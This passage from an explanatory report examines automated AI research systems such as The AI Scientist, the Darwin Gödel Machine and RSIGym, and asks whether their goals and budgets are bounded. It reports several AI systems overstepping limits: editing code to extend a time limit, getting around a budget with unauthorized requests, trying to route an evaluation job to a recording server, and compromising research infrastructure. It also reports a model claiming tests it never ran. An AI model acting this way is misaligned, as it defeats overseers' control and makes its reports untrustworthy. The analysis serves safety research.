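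The contest therefore sets a good-enough value for the model's loss, 3.28, but not for training time. Contestants gain nothing from a loss of 3.20, so when they find a way to lower the loss, they train for fewer steps and reach 3.28 sooner. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set the May 2026 record by adding a small adjustable component to the model's attention layers, after dozens of failed experiments. The improvement let them cut 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds.

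| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| 2024, Karpathy's starting point | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Early 2026 | 96.8 seconds |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |

The NanoGPT speedrun record in May 2026 was about a thirty-third of the original time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record had earlier stayed near 3 minutes for about half a year before falling again.

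In less than a year, AI agents went from struggling to reproduce the records to setting them. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reported that agents based on models such as o3-mini struggled to reproduce past records, even with a detailed description of the changes. An AI system called Aster later set the record of 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by making the kernels more efficient and removing repeated calculations. *Aster* (2026) reports that this improved the record by 1.6%, and lists two earlier AI systems that had improved it by 0.9% and 1.3%. According to METR (2026), the contest had credited four recent records to AI agents by April 2026.

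The largest automated attempt was on a separate track of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the training schedule, the starting values and a few other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Codex and Claude Code worked on this track for two weeks, using about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of processor time. When they began, the best public result was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Codex got down to 2,950 and Claude Code to 2,930, while the human record reached 2,990.

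The average training run in the experiment took 1.4 processor-hours, so using 2% fewer steps than the human record saves about 0.03 hours per run. At that rate, it would take roughly 500,000 runs to save the 14,000 hours the experiment used. Prime Intellect used idle processors, so the experiment cost less than that many hours normally would, but its value still has to come mainly from methods that work elsewhere. Some methods from the speedrun do. The optimizer Muon, for example, helped train the much larger model Kimi K2. Others may work only for a model this small or exploit the rules of the contest, and the finishing time doesn't show which methods will work elsewhere.

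### Training-speed tests in system cards

AI companies also measure how well their models can speed up training, but they do so to find out whether a model could automate much of AI research, which might call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report published with the model, lists among other tests one on optimizing kernels and one on training a language model. A score above a set threshold on such tests is a warning. A model that scores well below skilled people is unlikely to replace them, so a low score is reassuring.

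By June 2026, recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5. On the training test, Mythos 5 made a small model train 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*.

A speed-up score can keep rising after most of the possible time has been saved. If the original training takes an hour, a 35-fold speed-up cuts it to 103 seconds and a 70-fold speed-up cuts it to 51 seconds. Doubling the score saves only another 1.4% of the original hour.

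Mythos 5 passed the thresholds, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model could automate its research. The company stopped relying on the tests for that decision, though it still reported the results to show the trend. It now asks whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated its progress, which it judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic answered no to both for Mythos 5. Its main evidence was its staff's experience with the model, including mistakes that a competent researcher would have avoided, found in a sample of 886 everyday uses. In one case, the model reported that it had tested a change end to end, but it had never run the program, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

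These questions are closer to what the company wants to know than a training speed-up is, but they are harder to score automatically and depend more on the company's judgment. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 a month later, describing its research abilities as comparable to Mythos 5's.

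## Running pipelines that end in a research paper

Some automated research systems produce a paper instead of a faster program or a better-trained model. The best known is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with several universities. It chooses an idea, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. A run ends when the paper is complete, so the pipeline seems to have an end point that a kernel optimizer lacks.

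### The first version

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the original system, which starts from a template that people write for each topic. One template, for example, trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. *Nature* published a paper on both versions of the system in March 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The first version works in four steps:

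1. A language model proposes research ideas and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches a database of publications for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. A coding tool changes the template and runs up to five experiments, one after another, for up to two hours each. If an experiment crashes, the tool has up to four attempts to repair it.
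3. The model fills in a conference template section by section and looks for papers to cite.
4. An automated reviewer grades the result.

These limits are all counts or times, and none depends on whether the idea worked. The prompts also tell the model it doesn't have to use all its rounds or experiments, whereas autoresearch instructs its model never to stop.

A longer version of the *Nature* paper *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results in a supplement. In each test run, the system was given one or two example ideas and asked to generate 50 more. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 51 ideas into 37 complete papers for about $250. Their average review score was 2.97, on a scale where 4 means borderline reject and 5 borderline accept. The run ended when the system had worked through its ideas, regardless of how good the papers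 were.

When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Its objective gave it no reason to respect the limit, so such a limit is reliable only if the system can't change it.

### The second version's tree search

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer needs a template and writes its own starting code. It explores a tree of experiments, so it can return to an earlier one and develop it in a different direction.

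Each node in the tree is one experiment with its code, results and plots. The language model writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program for up to an hour. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it works, a second model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if that model finds a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading graph. The system then chooses several nodes to continue from. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, it picks a working node to improve, and a language model chooses the most promising one based on its scores, how its training went and the quality of its plots.

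The search has four stages, each with its own tree. The last column shows how many nodes the researchers allowed when they generated papers for a scientific workshop.

| Stage | Work | What ends it | Nodes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Build a simple version of the experiment | A prototype runs successfully | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training curves level off, and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 |
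| 3. Main research | Test the idea itself | The budget is spent | 12 |
| 4. Ablation | Change or remove one part at a time to see what it contributes | The budget is spent | 12 |

Before a controlling program moves the run to the next stage, a language model compares the results and selects the best node to start from. The system also repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report a mean and standard deviation.

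The first two stages therefore have a standard for "good enough," although a low one, while the stages that test the idea are limited only by a budget. In Stage 3, the system even discourages finishing early by suggesting more complex experiments when the current ones run well under the time limit.

The supplement gives a different rule for ending stage 2, which requires the code to outperform a baseline. The language model chooses the metrics for this comparison right after it settles on the idea. The two rules could end the stage at different points, because training can level off at a poor result. The model could also choose metrics that make the baseline easy to beat.

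If all 57 nodes took the full hour and ran one after another, the experiments would take 57 hours. The system runs several at once, and the researchers set a 15-hour limit for a whole paper. After the experiments, a language model drafts the paper and revises it using automatic checks on the formatting and figures. In one revision step, the model can end the work by replying "I am done."

The search can also run without producing a paper, as it did in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. The second version performed about as well as autoresearch, while the first version ranked in the bottom two of the six original agents. The second version usually took longer to find its first improvement, and more of its gains came in the second half of the run. In this test, it stopped because it had used all 100 of its steps, as autoresearch did.

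### How the automated reviewer scores a paper

The automated reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the published version, reviews the paper five times with the same prompt. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, scores qualities such as soundness and presentation, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance or rejection. The model then combines the five reviews into one, acting as the conference official who weighs them.

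Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of another conference, ICLR. For a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer also rejects.

| Measure | Human committee | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
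|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The model could not have seen the 2025 decisions during its training, so the last column is the fairest test. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs about as well as people, which is true of balanced accuracy. But the two make opposite mistakes. A human committee turns away about half the papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer lets through about half the papers that the conference rejected. (The comparison is also inexact because the two conferences had different submissions.)

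This matters if someone uses the reviewer as a filter. Suppose a pipeline writes 100 papers and 10 of them are good enough for the conference. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 55 papers, including 8 of the 10 good ones. A human committee would accept about 20, including 5 of the good ones.

The reviewer's strictness also depends on the wording of its prompt. In one test, it accepted 45% of the papers that had been rejected. Telling it to accept when unsure raised this to 88%, and telling it to reject when unsure lowered it to 18%. The stricter prompt also made it reject 41% of the papers that had been accepted, up from 15%.

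In the published experiments, the researchers used the reviewer mainly to compare versions of The AI Scientist. They did not train or direct the system to maximize the reviewer's score. Papers scored higher when the system used newer language models and when the last two stages had more nodes, up to a total of 32. The comparison of node budgets used six papers at each budget, based on the same three ideas. Each paper had five reviews, so the 30 scores behind each average are not independent.

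If the system revised every paper until it passed review, it would be optimizing for the review score, which it could raise without improving the research. The reviewer would be easy to mislead because it reads only the finished paper, not the code or the experiment records.

### Three submissions to a workshop

The researchers also submitted three papers by the second version to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results in machine learning. They had the organizers' permission and had agreed to withdraw any accepted papers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

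One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. ICLR's main conference accepted 32%, and the researchers judged none of their papers good enough for it.

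The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar elements. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. When the researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the reported accuracies less reliable. In the researchers' account of the reviews, no reviewer mentions this overlap, which would have been hard to find from the paper alone.

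People chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. According to the supplement, the system generated 161 ideas, and the researchers picked three. For each idea, they then selected one of several experimental attempts and one of several drafts. The successful paper was one of 24 drafts. The researchers' criteria included whether the code matched the idea and whether the citations and figures were in order.

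With its original prompt, the automated reviewer rated all three papers below the standard of a major conference. After the researchers adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the workshop's standard. This agrees with the human reviewers, but a random pick from the three papers would have had a one-in-three chance of agreeing too.

Two other systems, Carl and Zochi, had papers in peer review at around the same time, with more human help. Yamada and colleagues report that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. People steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures.

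### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several of the same researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves a coding agent instead of writing papers. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on coding tasks.

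The system begins with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration it selects an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model stays the same throughout, so any improvement comes from the software around it.

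After 80 iterations, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

During the search, each agent attempted at most 50 Polyglot tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of them. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7%, while the original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). With only 50 tasks, a score can easily be off by six or seven points by chance, so part of the apparent gain was probably luck. But most of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, although that run had never used them.

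The archive helped because progress was uneven. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements, as autoresearch does, would have discarded them. A version of the system without an archive, which always modified its latest working agent, did worse on both benchmarks.

Each run stopped when it reached 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues set no target, and they leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. They call the search open-ended because it keeps a variety of agents that may lead to later improvements. But they acknowledge that it has a single objective, whereas in a "true" open-ended process the tasks could change along with the agents.

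The agents can rewrite their own code but not the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Some later systems loosen this restriction. Hyperagents, for example, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search is guided by measuring the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). As more of the search becomes editable, designers have more reason to keep the budget in a separate program. Otherwise a system could give itself more iterations, much as the first AI Scientist tried to give itself more time.

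### Whether a finished paper is a target

A pipeline can finish a paper without reaching any particular score. The AI Scientist starts writing when it has used up its experiment budget, whether or not the experiments have produced a convincing result. The run ends when the paper is complete, so a finished run is weak evidence that the research is good enough.

A pipeline that ends in a paper could stop once it has enough evidence to answer its research question yes or no, an end point that most optimizers lack. An experiment that shows an idea doesn't work can still answer the question, as the workshop paper tried to do, whereas a search for a faster kernel has failed if it finds nothing faster. The AI Scientist doesn't check whether it has enough evidence, and its last two stages continue until the budget is gone, however clear the answer already is.

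The pipeline can also start a new paper as soon as it finishes one. The prompt for new ideas includes the earlier ones, so each paper can be one step in a longer series. At the maximum of 15 hours per paper, a single copy running continuously would produce about 580 papers a year. In UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, hopes for communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries in "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery." In such a process, each paper would be one output among many, like a candidate in AlphaEvolve's database.

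The workshop experiment, by contrast, had a target of at least one paper that passed peer review. Yamada and colleagues wanted to find out whether the system could produce such a paper, not how often it could do so. The researchers, rather than the software, set this target for the whole campaign, and human reviewers decided whether a paper had met it.

A user could try to automate the same target by generating papers until the automated reviewer accepts one. But that reviewer accepts about half the papers the conference rejected. If the pipeline's papers were similar in quality to those rejected papers, and each had an independent chance of passing, the pipeline would need about two attempts on average to get an unsuitable paper accepted. Human committees are stricter, but they have limited time, and Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm them.

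## Judging whether a research system's goal is bounded

A research system can be bounded in one part and unbounded in another. The AI Scientist ends each run when the paper is complete, but it can then start another, and no number of papers counts as enough. People asked whether the system is bounded may therefore give different answers, depending on which part they have in mind. It is more useful to ask separately whether the score, the run and the campaign are bounded.

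### Three questions for a reviewer

1. Does the score have a value that counts as enough? Look in the code and the task description for a number beyond which a better score makes no difference. A natural maximum, such as an accuracy of 1, is not an answer unless someone has decided that nothing less will do.
2. Does the run end, and on what condition? Find out which program or person checks the condition, and whether the agent can change it.
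3. Does the campaign end, or do people restart it from the last best result? Look for a total budget, a date or a result that would make the people behind it stop.

Imagining that the first candidate gets an excellent score helps answer the first question. In that case, AlphaEvolve would generate a second candidate, while the aerospace agent's controlling program would end the run.

| | AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | autoresearch | Aerospace agent |
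|---|---|---|---|
| A score that is enough | None | None | Yes, such as 0.7 or lower for docking |
| What ends a run | A limit on candidates or time | A person | A target, a plateau, a budget or a justified request from the agent |
| What ends the campaign | The customer stops starting new runs | Nothing in the design | The researchers ran one search per problem |

AlphaEvolve's runs are bounded, but the score they maximize is not. Customers can resume only paused runs, so a completed run can't continue. However, the service stores every program with its score, so a customer can start a new run from the best one. Customers have a regular reason to do this, because each run keeps the language model it began with and Google Cloud changed the default model three times between June and October 2026. A project can also have 30 active runs in each region at once. At the maximum of 100,000 candidates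 per run, that allows 3 million candidates per region, so the limit on one run is a poor guide to the size of a campaign.

Autoresearch has no end point at any of the three levels. Its five-minute limit applies to a single experiment, which is one level below these. Karpathy's stated goal of indefinite progress covers both the run and the campaign. In practice people do stop it, but the design doesn't specify when they should.

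The answers are most definite for the aerospace agent. For docking, a good enough result is a score of 0.7 or lower from a steering program that never enters the forbidden zone and succeeds in at least 80% of the test cases. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the researchers also use this target after the search, when they undo the agent's changes that seem to have no effect. They can adopt the simpler version if it still meets the target and clearly beats the starting configuration. A docking version with only two of the changes, more example flights and longer training, met both conditions. The researchers still named a more elaborate version as their best result because its scores were better and more consistent.

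The agent's options were also limited. It could adjust 12 settings for docking and 10 for the other problem, and only a person could add another. Autoresearch, by contrast, may change anything in its training file. The researchers plan to try other language models and to compare the agent more fairly with random search. They do not mention lowering the docking score further, which suggests that meeting the target was enough for them as well as for the software.

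The agent had no access to the target, so only the program around it could check whether a result was good enough. People who disagree about whether research systems are bounded often disagree about whether the agent or the program is the part that matters.

### The case for calling them bounded tools

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers see today's research systems as a step towards full automation, which could speed up progress and make AI harder to understand and control. Others see them as a mundane extension of existing practice.

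K. Eric Drexler set out a detailed version of the less alarming view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), several years before AlphaEvolve. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources in limited time. Developing AI is a set of such tasks, including designing models, gathering data, training and testing. Software could take over these tasks one by one, and each improvement could speed up the next round of development. AI technology would then improve recursively without any single program that rewrites itself or pursues progress as its own goal. People would still choose which services to build and use.

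Drexler accepted that someone could build an agent with broad, long-term goals. But he argued that people don't need one to get the benefits of very capable AI, because services could do the same work.

AlphaEvolve fits this account well because the language model only answers separate requests. "Maximize" describes what the ordinary code around it does, just as a route planner minimizes travel time and stops when it finds a route. Autoresearch fits less well because a single agent continues from one experiment to the next and its task has no time limit.

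Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that doing so doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough. The argument is about AI in general, so it supports the bounded-tools view of research systems only indirectly.

### How much people still decide

If people choose the problems and direct the work, they can also decide when it is finished. Evidence from AI companies suggests that they still do much of this.

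Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. In its October 2026 coverage of the findings, the news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure is a share of changes, so it doesn't measure how much work a person put into each one. It also covers ordinary software development, where people may step in more often than they do in an overnight search with an automatic score.

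The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a later statement from the same company, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later ones. People can steer most of that work, so his statement doesn't contradict the 88%. It is harder to reconcile with the finding about overall speed, although the report is an assessment from October and the interview gives one executive's view in late November.

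OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text, though this is a weak measure of who is in charge, because an instruction to continue from yesterday's best version takes only a few words. OpenAI also states directly that people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

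Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes three kinds of work by how much the worker decides. A junior employee carries out a task someone else has specified. A more experienced one is given a goal and works out how to reach it. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. By this standard, a model that writes one candidate for AlphaEvolve does the first kind of work, and an autoresearch agent does the second. Starting, redirecting and ending a campaign is the third kind, which people still mostly do.

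Human control doesn't guarantee that a campaign will end, however. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, and these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI expects the same to happen with future restrictions, because researchers can usually find another use for freed computing power. So a limit on one line of research may move work elsewhere without reducing the total much.

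### Why a budget may not be enough

A budget limits what a system can use but gives it no reason to regard any result as sufficient. This matters if the system includes an agent that can affect its own budget. Let *V*(*B*) be the highest expected score the agent can reach with a budget of *B*. A larger budget can't lower *V*, because the agent could leave the extra money unspent. If the agent can spend *d* to raise its budget by Δ, it gains whenever

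*V*(*B* − *d* + Δ) > *V*(*B*)

If the scores of candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an agent that could expand its budget from 100 candidates to 1,000 would raise its expected best score by about 0.7σ, even if doing so used up a tenth of the original budget. The goal of maximizing the score does nothing to discourage this. The agent would need some other reason to respect the limit, or it would have to be unable to change it.

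A target weakens this incentive but doesn't always remove it. If each candidate has an independent 2% chance of meeting the target, a budget of 100 candidates gives an 87% chance of success, and a budget of 200 gives 98%. Until the agent succeeds, it can still gain from a larger budget.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to an agent that has already succeeded, such as an AI whose goal was to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it still gains slightly by using more resources to check. In a research system, a noisy score could create the same incentive to keep measuring. A separate program that ends the run at the target avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't interfere with that program.

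Charging the agent for what it uses also changes its incentives. Under a fixed budget, the agent gains nothing by leaving money unspent. If its objective is the score minus the cost, the objective itself gives it a reason to stop once further gains no longer cover their cost, as in Weitzman's search problem. This works only if the objective subtracts the cost of every resource the agent can access.

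### Whether the argument applies to current systems

One reply is that current search loops don't plan beyond the next candidate. This is largely true of AlphaEvolve. A larger budget would improve the final result, but it makes no difference to a model answering a single request, and the code that selects parents can't seek more computing power.

An agent can benefit from a looser limit without having a long-term plan. When the first AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit, it was only trying to finish the current experiment. A short planning horizon is therefore weak protection when the agent can change the limit.

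The reply is weaker still for agents that work for hours or days. In RSIGym, agents can run several experiments at once and cancel unpromising ones, and doing this well requires thinking beyond the next candidate. Claude Opus 5, the agent that found a way around its budget, looked for it shortly after the run began, so it was not reacting to having run out of money. Its unauthorized requests also got around Meng and colleagues' rule that it could use only one model to generate training data.

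In another RSIGym run, which had no internet access, the same model tried to connect an evaluation job to a server in its own workspace that would have recorded the incoming requests. The network rules blocked the connection. These incidents show that a capable agent may test limits that a simple search loop would never encounter, but they don't show that the agent valued resources for their own sake. OpenAI had a more serious case in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with more restrictions.

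Other results from RSIGym count against the idea that agents always try to use as many resources as they can. GPT-6 Sol left most of its money unspent. OpenAI's three models all ended their runs voluntarily, after 1.7 to 2.4 hours on average, while the two Claude models worked for 4.7 to 7.5 hours. An agent that consistently maximized its expected score would usually have continued, unless it thought further work had no chance of helping. Current agents seem to have inconsistent habits about when to stop, which the formula doesn't describe well. A reviewer can't assume that limited planning will keep an agent within its budget, or that a maximizing goal will make it break out.

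The campaign raises a further problem when the product of one run can take part in the next. Meng and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a process that carries accepted changes into later rounds of improvement. Real recursive progress also requires those changes to make the later rounds work better. RSIGym has not yet tested this, because it measures what an agent achieves within a single run. In one case study, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself, and its score on a set of 37 tasks fell slightly, from 0.567 to 0.563.

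If such a series did work, a $500 budget per run would not limit how far it could go. The reviewer would need an answer to the third question, which is who decides whether the improved system starts another run and what would make them say no.

### Designs that aim for less than the maximum

Some researchers have tried to give the agent itself a more limited goal. The simplest design is a satisficing agent, which can stop at a target but doesn't have to, because the highest possible score also meets the target. Similarly, Bostrom argues that an agent that needs only a 95% chance of success could still choose a plan that does far more than necessary.

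Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that chooses partly at random. It starts from a base distribution, meaning a set of ordinary actions with the probability of each, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. This can make any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm can't be negative, then

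expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / *q*

With *q* = 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary action, so the bound is reassuring only if ordinary actions are very safe.

The earlier example of a faulty evaluator, in which one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug, shows how this could work in research. The table compares three ways of picking a winner from 10,000 candidates.

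| How the system picks the winner | Chance that it exploits the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Almost 100% | −1.0 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |

A small budget has a similar effect. If the candidates are drawn independently, picking the best of *n* makes any kind of candidate at most *n* times as likely to be picked as it was to appear in a single draw. The best of 100 therefore has the same guarantee as a random choice from the top 1%. This gives some support to the bounded-tools view, because a budget limits both the resources the search uses and how strongly it can select for rare exploits.

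The guarantee weakens quickly when a search builds on its own results. Suppose a system chooses each parent at random from the top 10% of the previous generation. Each generation can then make a harmful line of candidates up to 10 times as likely as it would be if parents were chosen completely at random. After five generations, the factor can reach 100,000. A limit on each run can weaken in the same way over a long series of runs.

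In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver describe aspiration-based agents, which aim for a chosen value or range instead of the maximum. Suppose a user wants to cut a program's running time by 120 milliseconds. The agent expects a small edit to save 100 milliseconds and a rewrite to save 140. If it chooses each with a probability of one half, the expected saving is 120. In a task with several steps, the agent updates its target after each step so that the overall expectation still matches the goal.

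A few features of existing research systems resemble these designs. The aerospace agent's controlling program satisfices when it stops at the target. Juneja and colleagues' moving threshold for rewards is similar to a quantilizer's cut-off, but their system still returns its best candidate.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer maximizing. If the evaluator in the example had no bug, the best of 10,000 candidates would have an average quality of 3.9, while a random choice from the top 1% would have 2.7. A user who trusts the evaluator would lose quality with no benefit by choosing at random, and one who doesn't trust it may do better to repair it. An evolving population also has no obvious base distribution, because each generation changes what is typical. An aspiration-based agent needs to predict the effect of each option, but a program's score is hard to predict before the program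 is written.

Developers can also check a candidate before anyone uses it. A kernel that exploits the evaluator does little damage if someone rejects it after the search, so developers can let the system maximize and rely on later tests to catch such exploits. This works less well for an agent with login details and network access, because its actions can have effects before anyone checks the result.
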